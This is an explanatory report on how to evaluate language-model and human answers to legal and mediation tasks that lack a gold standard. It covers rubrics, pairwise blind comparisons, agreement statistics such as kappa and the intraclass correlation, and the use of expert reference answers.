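# Evaluating AI answers to legal and mediation tasks when there is no gold standard

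## Gold standards and the legal tasks that lack one

To evaluate a large language model, a program that produces text in response to instructions, researchers usually give it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. Lawyers, courts and people in dispute now use these models for work that has no known answers, such as advising a client, drafting a clause or helping two people settle a quarrel. A survey cited in *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found that the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in one year. Judging the quality of work that has no known answers is a separate problem from marking a test.

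Party A asks Party B to delete a picture of A from social media. B refuses and makes fun of A. A mediator reads the exchange and has to write to both of them. One possible message asks them to stop insulting each other, then tells B to delete the picture because keeping it without A's consent is illegal. Another asks for a respectful tone and suggests that B post a different image that both of them find funny. There is no gold standard for deciding which message is correct.

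Both messages come from *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on 50 invented disputes. A person wrote the message about the law, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the one about a replacement image. An evaluator who did not know who had written which preferred GPT-4o's. A lawyer might well have preferred the other, and nothing in the dispute would prove either choice wrong.

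### What a mediator does

The Singapore Convention, a United Nations treaty on settlements reached through mediation, defines mediation as an attempt by the parties to reach an amicable settlement with the help of a third person who has no authority to impose one. Unlike a judge, who can order B to take the picture down, a mediator can only help A and B agree on what to do about it. An *intervention message* is a message that a mediator sends for this purpose. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes the mediator's job as building rapport with the parties, thinking creatively about solutions and finding shared interests. The paper's experimental platform for online disputes instructs GPT-4 to remain neutral.

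A legally correct message can be a bad one in mediation because the mediator must stay neutral. If the law favors A and the mediator tells B so, the mediator has in effect ruled on the dispute, and B has good reason to stop listening. The mediator cannot order B to do anything, so the mediation may not recover. The American Arbitration Association's *How to Avoid Common Ethical Mistakes as a Neutral or an Advocate* explains that lawyers who mediate must be neutral and must make clear that they do not provide legal advice. An Arkansas rule, which Justia reproduces, forbids mediators to give legal advice to any party during the process.

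The law still matters in mediation. Tan and colleagues took their list of 13 types of intervention from a Canadian Department of Justice guide, and one of the 13 is helping the parties realistically evaluate their alternatives to settlement. A mediator could do that by asking B what would happen if A went to court. The replacement-image message also has a weakness, because it invites A to bargain over something A may already be legally entitled to.

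### Gold standards, reference answers and non-verifiable tasks

A *gold standard* is a set of answers that evaluators treat as correct and mark other answers against. When the answers are short and fixed, it is an answer key. A *reference answer* is one expert-written answer to a single task, which evaluators compare with other answers to that task.

The picture dispute is a *non-verifiable task*: no procedure can settle whether an answer is correct. If someone still made the message about the law the reference answer, the replacement-image message would lose marks for differing from it, even though a competent mediator could properly send it. In legal work generally, a *defensible alternative* is an answer that differs from the reference but that a competent lawyer could properly give. Marking defensible alternatives as errors is the main danger of treating one answer as the gold standard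 when none exists.

A legal task without a gold standard can still have wrong answers. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, accepts that many legal questions have no single "legal ground truth" but denies that this makes legal answers impossible to evaluate. Most tasks that can't be verified as a whole contain some parts that can be. For example, a letter of advice is wrong if it misstates the filing deadline, whatever one thinks of its strategy.

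### Three kinds of legal task

It helps to sort legal tasks by what an evaluator has available to mark against.

**Closed questions** have an answer key. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. Does the common law govern the contract, or does the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods in the United States? The Code does, because a bike is a movable good. Document review in litigation also belongs in this category, because the set of documents is fixed and lawyers can label a sample as relevant or irrelevant at reasonable cost. The evaluator can then calculate what share of the relevant documents the software found. Williams points out that American courts have accepted software for this work on such evidence for over a decade.

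**Open questions with a fair reference answer** call for free text, but experts can write down the core of a good answer beforehand. For example, LegalBench includes a question on the four requirements for a class action to go ahead under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The reference answer is "Numerosity, commonality, typicality, adequacy", but a model may explain these at length, or in another order, and still be right. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), which covers environmental law enforcement, has harder open tasks, such as planning an on-site inspection and finding gaps in the evidence. Different responses can be valid, so the marking uses a reference answer and a list of core requirements. A response that omits any of these requirements fails.

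**Bespoke work** covers advice, drafting and mediation, where several quite different answers are defensible. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 such tasks from commercial practice. In one, a lawyer emails a client about what the client may not do between signing a deal and closing it. In another, the lawyer redrafts an indemnification clause, a promise to cover another party's losses, to favour the client more. A timid redraft gives up terms the client could have won, while an aggressive one may lead the other side to reject it, and the right balance depends on the client and the deal. Case outcomes can't serve as a gold standard either because, as Yang and colleagues note, a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law is clearly on its side.

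The name of a task does not always show whether it has a gold standard. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) places court filings and automated mediation among the tasks that need creativity, reasoning or judgment, and redaction among the more easily checked tasks of information processing. But it also describes *Kaiser Aluminum Warrick v. US Magnesium*, in which the parties disputed how much of certain documents to redact until the court ordered one side to restore the relevant passages. Lawyers would agree on most redactions and litigate over a few. Evaluators therefore need to look at the individual items in a test before deciding that an answer key will work.

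### What a key allows, and where it stops helping

LegalBench (Guha et al.) is the best-known English-language collection of legal questions with answer keys. It contains 162 tasks from 36 sources, and in 155 of them the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, so a program can mark them. Because one answer is far more common than another in some tasks, LegalBench uses balanced accuracy, which averages the model's success rates for each possible answer. If 90 of 100 contract clauses lack an audit right, a model that always answers "no" gets 90% by ordinary accuracy but 50% by balanced accuracy.

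An answer key makes it easy to compare models and to repeat the comparison. The testing company Vals AI has used LegalBench to compare 149 models. According to its *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), the top three on 1 October 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 88.56%, its Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The gap between first and second place is about one question in 2,000, which is too small to matter to a law firm choosing between them.

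An answer key also covers only the final answer. In one LegalBench question, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000, and the model must say whether a federal court can hear the case. The correct answer is no, because a federal court can hear such a case only if the parties come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000. GPT-3.5 answered no, but explained that the parties failed the first condition because they came from different states, which is what that condition requires. The response still gets full marks when graded against the key.

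Guha and colleagues addressed this problem by having a person with legal training read the models' explanations, using a guide to the inferences each should contain. On the family of tasks that includes this question, GPT-3.5 averaged 78.0 for its outcomes, but only 58.5% of its explanations were free of errors and only 44.2% contained any real analysis.

The larger limit, which Guha and colleagues state themselves, is that LegalBench includes only questions with objectively correct answers, so it does not help with those on which "reasonable minds may differ". *OpenExempt* (2026), a newer set of tests on bankruptcy law, has the same restriction. Neither covers bespoke work, and a high score on closed questions is poor evidence of how well a model does it. Gemini 4 Argon, third on LegalBench with 88.30%, also led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a test of complete pieces of legal work involving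 documents and spreadsheets, but passed only 27.08% of the tasks there on 19 November 2026. The tasks and the marking differ, so the gap between the two scores is not a meaningful measure, but it would be badly misleading to treat 88% as a general grade for legal ability.

### Judging answers without a key

Without an answer key, a *rater*, either a person or a model, has to judge the answers. There are two main ways to organise this work.

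A *rubric* is a list of criteria, fixed in advance, that each add or subtract points. A rubric for the picture dispute might add two points for acknowledging A's concern, add two for proposing a step that both parties could accept, and subtract three for assigning blame. The message about the law would lose three points. Whoever writes the rubric decides how a mediator should behave, and the raters only apply that decision.

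In a *pairwise comparison*, a rater sees two answers to the same task and says which is better. Nobody has to define quality beforehand, but the rater's reasons may remain unknown. The usual summary is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that an answer or system wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. A model with five wins, two ties and three losses has a win rate of 60%.

Either method can be a *blind evaluation*, in which raters do not know who or what wrote each answer. Otherwise, raters may mark an answer up or down just because they know a machine wrote it.

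The rater can also be an *LLM judge*, a large language model that rates the answers of other models or of people. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2024 Chinese legal AI competition, where a model scored legal consultations for coherence, relevance, legal accuracy and correct references to the law. An LLM judge is much cheaper than a panel of lawyers, but somebody has to check its reliability too.

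### Measuring agreement and order

Raters of bespoke work will disagree, so an evaluator should report *inter-rater agreement*, the extent to which different raters give the same verdict on the same answers. High agreement is only partly reassuring, because raters may all be responding to the same surface features, such as length. Agreement is also separate from *construct validity*, which is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with the bar exam, the test for entry to the American legal profession. The exam overemphasises subject knowledge and underemphasises practical skill, so a model's high score is weak evidence that it can serve clients, even if examiners mark the papers consistently.

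**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two raters who put answers into categories, after allowing for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers each label ten client emails as acceptable or not. Both accept seven, both reject one, and each accepts a different one of the remaining two. They agree on 80% of the emails, but two people who each accepted 80% of emails at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each lawyer had accepted five emails and they had still agreed on eight, kappa would be 0.60. For ordered ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better", a weighted version penalises near misses less than opposite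 verdicts.

**The intraclass correlation** is a similar measure for numerical scores. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. Suppose one rater gives three draft clauses 4, 6 and 8 points, and a stricter colleague gives them 2, 4 and 6. The clauses' average scores are 3, 5 and 7, with a variance of 4. The raters' averages are 6 and 4, with a variance of 2. There is no other variation, so the intraclass correlation is 4 / (4 + 2), or about 0.67.

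This statistic has several versions, and a published figure means little unless the researchers say which one they used. One version ignores consistent differences in strictness between raters and would give these two a perfect 1. Another measures the reliability of the raters' average score instead of a single rater's score and would give 0.80.

**Rank correlation** compares two orderings of the same items. It runs from 1, when the orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Yang and colleagues use Spearman's version to check whether raters recover an order of quality that the researchers built into the answers. For *n* items without ties, the evaluator takes the difference *d* between each item's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up:

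rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

If three memos are good, middling and poor by design, and a rater puts the good one first but swaps the other two, the rank differences are 0, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. With three items and no ties, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. One swapped pair therefore changes the result a lot, and an evaluator needs many such tasks to get a meaningful average.

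## Deciding whether a human-written answer can serve as the reference

Once an experienced lawyer has written a reference answer, other people or a program can mark a thousand answers against it, which saves a lot of work. But every mark then depends on what that one lawyer wrote, so an evaluator should check three things before adopting it: whether experts who work independently agree on the task, whether marking against this answer would penalise defensible alternatives, and whether it is at least as good as the answers being marked.

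### Do independent experts agree?

Experts often agree less than an evaluator would hope. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, studied a one-hour contracts question that 16 American law schools had put in their final exams. The professors graded the same 80 answers, five from each school, on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.58, so a little over half the variation in one professor's grades came from differences between the answers. The average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

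Klein and Hart described a reliability of 0.58 as high agreement. Nagl (2026) cites the same figure in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* as evidence that human graders disagree. Both readings are fair, because 0.58 is high enough to tell strong essays from weak ones in general, but not high enough to trust one professor's grade for one essay.

Graders can disagree widely even when they have the same model answer. Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking a different grade"), sent 23 graders 15 student scripts from a mock exam in administrative law, along with the facts of the case and a proposed solution. Each script received 15 or 16 grades on the German scale, which runs from 0 to 18 points with a pass at 4. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, and one script received both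 a 4 and a 14. Four scripts had a failing average, yet 27 of their 61 grades were passes. Hufeld did not require marking experience, so senior examiners might have agreed more closely.

Lawyers also disagree on yes-or-no questions. French courts sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. For example, a court that refuses to infer bad faith from growing rent arrears is applying Article 2274, which presumes good faith. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) had two legal experts judge whether a court passage applied a given article, for 1,015 passage-article pairs. The experts agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.33.

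Those pairs were hard by design, because the researchers kept only pairs that an AI model had flagged as likely matches. On 100 pairs that the model had rejected, the same two experts disagreed only twice. Agreement depends on the items as well as the experts, so an evaluator should measure it on a sample of the actual test items instead of using a figure from another study.

The most direct way to check a reference answer would be to have two or three lawyers write answers independently, then compare their conclusions. The studies above measured how experts grade or label existing text, so they are only indirect evidence of whether lawyers writing their own answers would agree.

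### How many graders to average

If one grader is unreliable, the usual remedy is to ask several and average their grades. The **Spearman-Brown formula** predicts how much this helps. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* graders has a reliability of:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Three graders with a reliability of 0.58 each have a combined reliability of 1.74 / 2.16, or about 0.81. Reaching 0.90 would take seven graders. For 17 graders, the combined reliability is 9.86 / 10.28, or about 0.96, which matches the figure for the full panel of law professors. Nagl counts 17 professors and Klein and Hart's abstract has 16 schools, but the result is about 0.96 either way.

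The formula works because averaging reduces the noise without changing the differences between essays. Suppose 58 parts of the variation in one professor's grades come from the essays and 42 parts are noise. Averaging the grades of three professors keeps the 58 parts and cuts the noise to a third, or 14 parts. The reliability is then 58 / (58 + 14), or 0.81 again.

Human judgments contain a lot of noise to remove, in law and elsewhere. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) found that random error and readers' personal preferences accounted for more than half the variability in grades when many judges marked the same student papers.

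But averaging only removes errors that differ from one grader to the next. If every professor likes long essays, the average will favour long essays. Klein and Hart also had two laymen grade the answers, and the laymen's average grades correlated 0.63 with the professors'. People without legal training could evidently see some of what the professors agreed on. The graders also have to work separately, because Nagl notes that a second grader agrees more with the first grade after seeing it.

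### What averaging erases

Averaging makes sense when graders differ because of slips, mood or strictness. It is misleading when they differ on a matter of principle.

Suppose ten mediators use a scale of 1 to 10 to rate the message telling B that keeping A's picture is illegal. Five believe that a mediator should never state the law, and give it a 2. The other five believe that the parties need to know where they stand legally, and give it an 8. The average is 5, which suggests a mediocre message, although none of the ten thinks it is mediocre. A large new panel would probably split the same way and also average about 5, so the average would look reliable while still hiding the disagreement.

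Hufeld treats the average of the 15 or 16 grades as the best estimate of a script's "true" grade. This is a standard assumption in test theory, but it presupposes one true grade. Using a third expert to break ties has the same problem. In the French study, a third expert decided the 339 pairs on which the first two disagreed, and sided with the stricter of them 73.5% of the time. One person's judgment therefore settled a third of the gold standard. Replacing the experts with LLM judges may not restore the minority view either, because most LLM judges sided with the majority in a Thai bar exam study that Nagl reviews.

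### Reading annotations as a survey of views

An evaluator can instead keep the disagreement among experts. In *Conceptual Questions in Developing Expert-Annotated Data*, Ma, Waldon and Nyarko (2023) report a small pilot study in which highly trained experts differed markedly over whether bespoke contracts were coherent as whole documents. Ma and her co-authors argue that the usual approach to annotation needs rethinking for such work, so that it makes full use of the experts' judgments.

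An evaluator can treat the annotations as a survey of professional opinion. If seven of ten lawyers would accept a contract and three would not, the evaluator records the split and the lawyers' reasons instead of labeling the contract "acceptable". The evaluator then scores a model's answer by the share of professionals who support it, rather than marking it right or wrong.

There is good evidence that disagreement among the experts is informative. Floro and colleagues tested ten models on the French passages, and all of them made a disproportionate share of their errors on the pairs the experts disputed. For the best combination of models, two-thirds of the false positives were on those pairs, which made up only a third of the data. An overall score would not have shown this pattern. Nagl cites research in which LLM judges performed up to 31% worse when they were chosen for their match with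 a single forced label. Nagl recommends accepting a set of grades when several are defensible.

A survey needs a large and varied sample, though. If seven of ten lawyers accept an answer, the true share among all such lawyers could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Ten lawyers from one firm may also share habits, and lawyers who usually act for landlords may see a lease differently from those who act for tenants. Few evaluations of legal AI can afford enough experts to deal with both problems.

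The more serious objection is that a survey counts mistakes as opinions. If three of ten lawyers get a filing deadline wrong, the correct deadline gets 70% support, even though it is the only right answer. An evaluator has to remove the errors before treating the remaining answers as opinions.

### When one expert is simply wrong

Some disagreements between experts disappear once they have the same information. Xu and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcome of 40 cases at the European Court of Human Rights and highlight the words that supported their predictions. The specialists agreed little on what to highlight, with an average kappa of 0.24. Xu and colleagues found that the main cause was missing context, ahead of other possible causes such as real ambiguity in the law, careless annotation and personal perspective.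 For instance, the specialists knew that an applicant had relied on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but not on which of its several parts, so they could highlight different words because they had different parts in mind.

Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), four law students labelled paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions by style of reasoning, separating "formal" passages, which apply a rule mechanically, from "grand" ones, which also weigh social and political consequences. Agreement rose after the team added a chart that broke the decision into guided questions, but only to 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. A chart like this can help people apply a concept, but it can also produce agreement by building one side of a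 real dispute into the instructions.

These studies suggest a way to sort disputed items:

1. **Look for something that settles the point**, such as a statute, a date or a document in the file. If it exists, the expert who contradicts it is wrong, even if most of the panel made the same mistake.
2. **Check that the experts answered the same question from the same facts.** If they did not, correct the instructions and ask again.
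3. **Show each expert the other's reasons and let both revise.** If both keep their answers, and each can defend theirs consistently with serious reasons, the disagreement is legitimate and both answers should stand.

In the picture dispute, the question of whether B may lawfully keep the picture falls under the first step, because local law may well settle it. Whether a mediator should tell B the answer is more likely to remain open after all three steps.

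It is not always clear whether an answer is an error or a defensible reading. In the French study, the third expert found that 43.4% of the disputed passages only described facts or the parties' claims, with no judicial reasoning, which would mean that whoever had answered yes was wrong. But Floro and colleagues point out that in a borderline case the court has to go through the facts to decide whether the rule applies, so the sentence that applies the rule can read like a finding of fact. Some of those yes answers may therefore be defensible.

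### Would the reference penalise defensible alternatives?

Even if most experts would write much the same answer, marking against it can be unfair to those who would answer differently. German law has a developed doctrine on this, called *answer latitude* (*Antwortspielraum*), because state exams control entry to the legal profession. An examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. Nagl traces the doctrine to two decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court from 17 April 1991.

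Under answer latitude, an examiner may not mark a defensible conclusion as wrong, but may give it fewer points if the arguments for it are thin. Courts fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong, but they give examiners much more room to judge matters such as structure and persuasiveness. An evaluator of AI answers can likewise take off marks for poor reasoning, but never just because a conclusion differs from the reference.

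Scoring an answer against a reference is hard because one different conclusion can change the rest of the answer. Suppose the reference finds that a contract exists and spends most of its length on damages. An answer that defensibly finds no contract will never reach damages. If the contract question is worth four points and damages six, a split Nagl uses for a similar example, even a perfect answer that finds no contract gets only four out of ten. Marking it out of four instead would give it full marks for much less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for such cases.

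Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a marking guide for law exams, warns graders that the model solution often contains only one possible route and that any well-reasoned solution can earn a good grade. If many students take a route that the solution does not cover, the guide suggests contacting whoever set the exam. Likewise, when several AI answers depart from the reference in the same way, the evaluator should ask whoever wrote the reference about them before taking off marks.

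#### Similarity scores

The danger is greatest when a program scores answers by how closely they resemble the reference. ROUGE, a common family of metrics, counts the words or word sequences that two texts share. If the reference is "The tenant may withhold rent", the answer "The tenant may not withhold rent" contains all five of its words, so the simplest version of ROUGE gives it 100% for coverage, although it means the opposite. The answer "She can stop paying until repairs are done" agrees with the reference but gets 0% because the two have no words in common.

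**BERTScore** is meant to avoid this by using a language model to compare words by meaning, so that "stop paying" can count as close to "withhold rent". Neither BERTScore nor ROUGE does well on legal text. Nagl reports a study of legal summaries in which experts' scores correlated only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE and 0.07 with BERTScore. In another study, on analyses of case law, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. Similarity to a reference is therefore not an acceptable measure of legal quality, however good the reference is.

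An LLM judge given the reference does better than word-matching, but it can still favour answers that follow the reference's reasoning. On BenGER, a set of German case solutions that Nagl helped create, such a judge differed from human graders most on presentation and on results reached by other lines of reasoning. According to Nagl's review, nobody had yet tested an automatic grader of legal answers by giving it defensible alternative answers.

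An evaluator can run a small version of that test in an afternoon. A lawyer writes a competent answer that reaches a defensible conclusion different from the reference's, and the evaluator marks it against the reference as planned. If the answer loses marks for its conclusion, the evaluator should add the alternative to the marking guide or stop using a single reference for that task.

### Is the human answer good enough?

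A reference also limits how well an answer can score. If a model's answer includes a risk that the lawyer missed, a marker who follows the reference closely will give no credit for it or even treat it as an error. This matters little when the lawyer is far better than the models, but in some comparisons raters have preferred the models' answers to human ones. A lawyer's title or experience is therefore not enough to qualify an answer as the reference. Other experts should compare it blind with the answers it would be used to mark, and if it is not clearly at least as good, it should be evaluated alongside them instead of serving as the reference.

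Human references still work well for many questions that a statute settles. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions about fire safety that people had put to the South Korean government, with the official answers from the National Fire Agency. One person asked how to measure the area of a floor with an open-air corridor, to see whether it counted as a "windowless floor". A fire safety decree refers to a building decree, which defines floor area by the centrelines of the walls. A reader can follow the citations and check the answer.

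When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered these questions with the relevant provisions supplied, its answer beat the official one in only 17.52% of comparisons. GPT-4o was also the judge, so independent raters need to confirm the figure, and today's much stronger models might do better. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that human references are obsolete.

Chae and colleagues also had two of the paper's authors mark GPT-4o's answers as correct or incorrect. The two reached a kappa of 0.88, and the paper notes that they didn't need specialised legal expertise because they had the official answers and the provisions. They agreed far more than Hufeld's graders, who also had a model solution but had to score a whole essay from 0 to 18. Chae's graders only had to decide whether an answer matched a short official ruling. Their agreement shows that the official answers were easy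 to apply, but it isn't independent evidence that those answers were right.

Even here, which model scored higher depended on the method of comparison. With the full provisions, Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, scored 38.96 on one version of ROUGE, against 26.49 for GPT-4o. But when an LLM judge checked the content against the official answers, it accepted only 17.95% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 58.97% of GPT-4o's. The judge was also too strict. In the check against human raters, it rejected about 15% of the answers they had accepted, mostly when the official answer was brief. A reference for a statutory question should therefore state which details an answer must contain and which are optional.

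The reference should also carry a date. South Korea split its fire safety code into two new codes in 2022, and Chae and colleagues warn that models trained on older text often give obsolete standards. Grading against a reference written before the reform would mark those obsolete standards as correct.

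## Setting up a blind comparison of human and model answers

If a human answer is not clearly good enough to serve as the reference, the evaluator can instead run a blind pairwise comparison between it and a model's answer. The result depends on choices the evaluator makes before judging starts: who writes the tasks and the human answers, what instructions the human writers and the model get, how to hide authorship, who judges, what to ask the judges and whether to allow ties.

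Two studies show how much these decisions matter. The picture dispute comes from a mediation experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), which used 50 invented disputes. Raters found GPT-4o's message better than the human one in 60% of cases, and better or equal in 84%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the result is out of date, but the design is still worth studying. In a larger comparison, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen contract law professors answered the kind of questions students ask after class, then blindly compared their colleagues' answers with those of two Google systems. They preferred the Google systems' answers in 75.33% of the comparisons.

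### Who writes the tasks

Real disputes would be the best test of a mediator, but the messages people exchange are private and researchers can rarely get them. Tan and colleagues therefore wrote their own disputes and varied what made them difficult: strong emotions, complicated facts, confusion, deadlock or conflicting evidence. In one, a request to keep some dogs quiet escalates into threats. In another, a manufacturer blames the customer for a broken laptop and refuses to repair it under warranty.

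Every dispute consisted of four messages between A and B, after which the mediator had to step in. That made the disputes easy to compare, but the experiment didn't test how well a mediator decides when to step in or deals with the parties' replies, both of which a working mediator has to do.

Salinas and colleagues had each professor submit two questions in each of four categories: recalling a case or statute, explaining a doctrine, applying the law to invented facts, and policy. The researchers then picked ten per category. In one of the invented cases, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz Island, then revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. The question is whether the winner can insist on the prize.

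Practitioners' questions are realistic, but they may not be the kind the evaluator wants to study. Salinas and colleagues chose law because so much of it has no single right answer, yet the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions, including the one about the race, as having a clear answer. They labelled only ten as unclear, so the study is only partly about non-verifiable tasks. The mix of questions probably didn't drive the result, since the models' advantage was similar across categories and labels, but ten questions provide only weak evidence about open ones.

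The judges can also write the tasks. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, legal experts wrote prompts that reflected how they would use a language model in their daily work, then judged the responses. A judge who wrote the prompt knows what a useful answer would contain, but may also have one particular answer in mind and grade the responses against it.

### Who writes the human answers

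The *human baseline* is the set of human answers that a model's answers are compared with. The significance of a win for the model depends on who wrote them. In studies of legal tasks, the writers have ranged from people with no training in the task to the top scorer in a professional exam.

The writers in the mediation experiment were the authors and six law students, though Tan and colleagues described all of them as co-authors in an earlier version of the paper. None of the writers had mediation experience or spoke English as a first language. To avoid bias, nobody wrote the mediator's message for a dispute they had invented.

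In the contracts study, each professor answered ten questions that other professors had submitted. All 16 taught from the same casebook, so most of the questions fell within their normal teaching. The researchers had invited all 60 professors who had used the casebook in the previous four years. Those who took part were more likely than the 60 as a whole to teach at a top-14 law school (38% against 22%) and to have tenure (94% against 83%). Judging by these credentials, they were a strong baseline.

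A baseline of one person is risky. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) compared five models with one lawyer who had a year's experience, using tasks about a customer who found an insect in her drink. Law students rated the lawyer's case summary slightly below those of all five models. With only one lawyer in the comparison, we can't tell whether the models could outdo junior lawyers at summaries or this lawyer was bad at them.

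The result of a comparison can depend heavily on which experts are recruited. In the study by Salinas and colleagues, the most successful professor won 51.15% of comparisons with the models, and the least successful won 2.96%. The study would have found professors and models about equal if it had included only the first professor, and the models far better if it had included only the second.

Evaluators should describe the human baseline in detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires evaluators to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. The same list would suit legal evaluations.

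### What to tell each side

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people and models under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. This is a good rule, but identical instructions can still favour one side.

Tan and colleagues gave the human writers and GPT-4o similar conditions. Each human writer chose one to three of the 13 intervention types from the Canadian guide, then wrote one or two sentences for each. GPT-4o also chose its own types, and raters compared its choice with the human's. But GPT-4o had to write its message using the types the human had chosen. Otherwise, a rater who seemed to prefer its message might have preferred its choice of types instead.

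Rating the plan and the message separately can reveal differences that a single overall rating would hide. In the picture dispute, the human writer planned to promote a productive level of emotional expression and propose a solution that met both parties' interests. GPT-4o planned to help the parties understand each other, acknowledge their concerns and encourage flexibility. The human's plan won, but when both wrote a message from that plan, GPT-4o's message won. For the solution, the human wrote about the law, while GPT-4o proposed a replacement picture.

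This setup makes the task somewhat artificial. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that real mediators may not compose a message in blocks or pick from a list before they write.

The professors and models in the contracts study worked under less similar conditions. Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research if they could. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer as a contracts professor would in office hours, briefly and without bullet points. They gave NotebookLM, the other Google system, a similar prompt and access to the casebook. That access does not explain the models' success, because Gemini, which lacked it, did better than NotebookLM.

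The researchers also matched the models' answers to the professors' in length. They had asked the professors to imagine a long line of students and an important faculty meeting to get to, and to supply sample answers with their questions. The middle half of these samples ran from 50 to 108 words, with an average of about 90. The researchers instructed both models to stay in that range, aim for 90 words, and go up to 155, the length of the longest sample, only if nuance required it. This removed the most obvious difference between a professor's answer and a chatbot's, although longer answers still tended to win.

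Three minutes is a much tighter limit for a person than for a model. It is fair in a study of office hours, where professors answer on the spot, but it would be unfair in a study of legal memos. Hemrajani gave the lawyer six hours per task. However, the lawyer received a prompt that three research assistants had developed by testing what worked on the models, and a senior lawyer would probably brief a junior differently.

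Writers may also behave differently if they know their answers will be compared with a model's. The professors knew this, which may have made them try harder. Hemrajani's lawyer did not know what the work was for, which is closer to ordinary legal work.

A poor prompt can put the model at a disadvantage. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam for Advocates-on-Record, the only lawyers who may file cases in India's Supreme Court. The prompts told the models to be "verbose" while keeping the marks for each question in mind. The graders complained of digressions and padding, which they called "slop", and the prompts may have caused some of it.

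### How to hide authorship

Removing the names from the answers is not enough to blind the judges. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) showed members of the British public legal advice from a lawyer and from a language model. In two experiments, participants who had not been told the source were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's. In a separate experiment, 110 participants did better than chance at telling the two apart, so readers can evidently pick up cues to authorship. A judge who recognises the model's answer may mark it up or down for that reason alone.

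Layout is the easiest cue to remove when hiding which answers came from a model. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested an OpenAI model on the legal citation exams that American law reviews set for student applicants. The researchers copied the model's answers into the same layout as the students' answers, and the law reviews graded them alongside real applications, blind where feasible.

Salinas and colleagues standardised the typography, randomised which answer appeared on the left and made sure no professor judged their own answer. They left in remarks such as "This is a great question!" because many professors had written them too, and warned the judges not to treat them as a sign of AI.

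The messages in the mediation experiment contained more clues about whether a person or a model wrote them. Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o often used phrases such as "I completely understand", and that grammar mistakes may have counted against the human messages. Anyone who had used a chatbot could probably have guessed the author of some messages.

Blinding can also fail because of how the evaluator arranges the answers. In the Indian exam study, each grader received three pairs of scripts, one for each model, and the same human script appeared in all three. An attentive grader could therefore identify the human script because it was repeated. Some model answers were even easier to spot because they opened with phrases like "As an aspiring Advocate on Record...". Juvekar and colleagues acknowledge that graders often wrote in their comments that they suspected AI had written an answer.

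An easy check is to ask the raters to guess whether a human or a model wrote each answer. Hemrajani did this and found that only 27% of respondents thought a human wrote the lawyer's case summary, while 61% thought a human wrote the one by Anthropic's Claude 3. Prejudice in favour of machines is therefore unlikely to explain the low score for the lawyer's summary. It is safer to ask for guesses after all the ratings are in, because raters who expect the question may try to identify the author instead of judging the work.

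### Who judges

Raters need to know what good work looks like. Those in the mediation experiment had no more mediation experience than the writers, so they could say which message they liked but not reliably which one a professional would send. Each dispute also received only one rating for the intervention types and one for the overall quality of the messages, so nobody can calculate inter-rater agreement.

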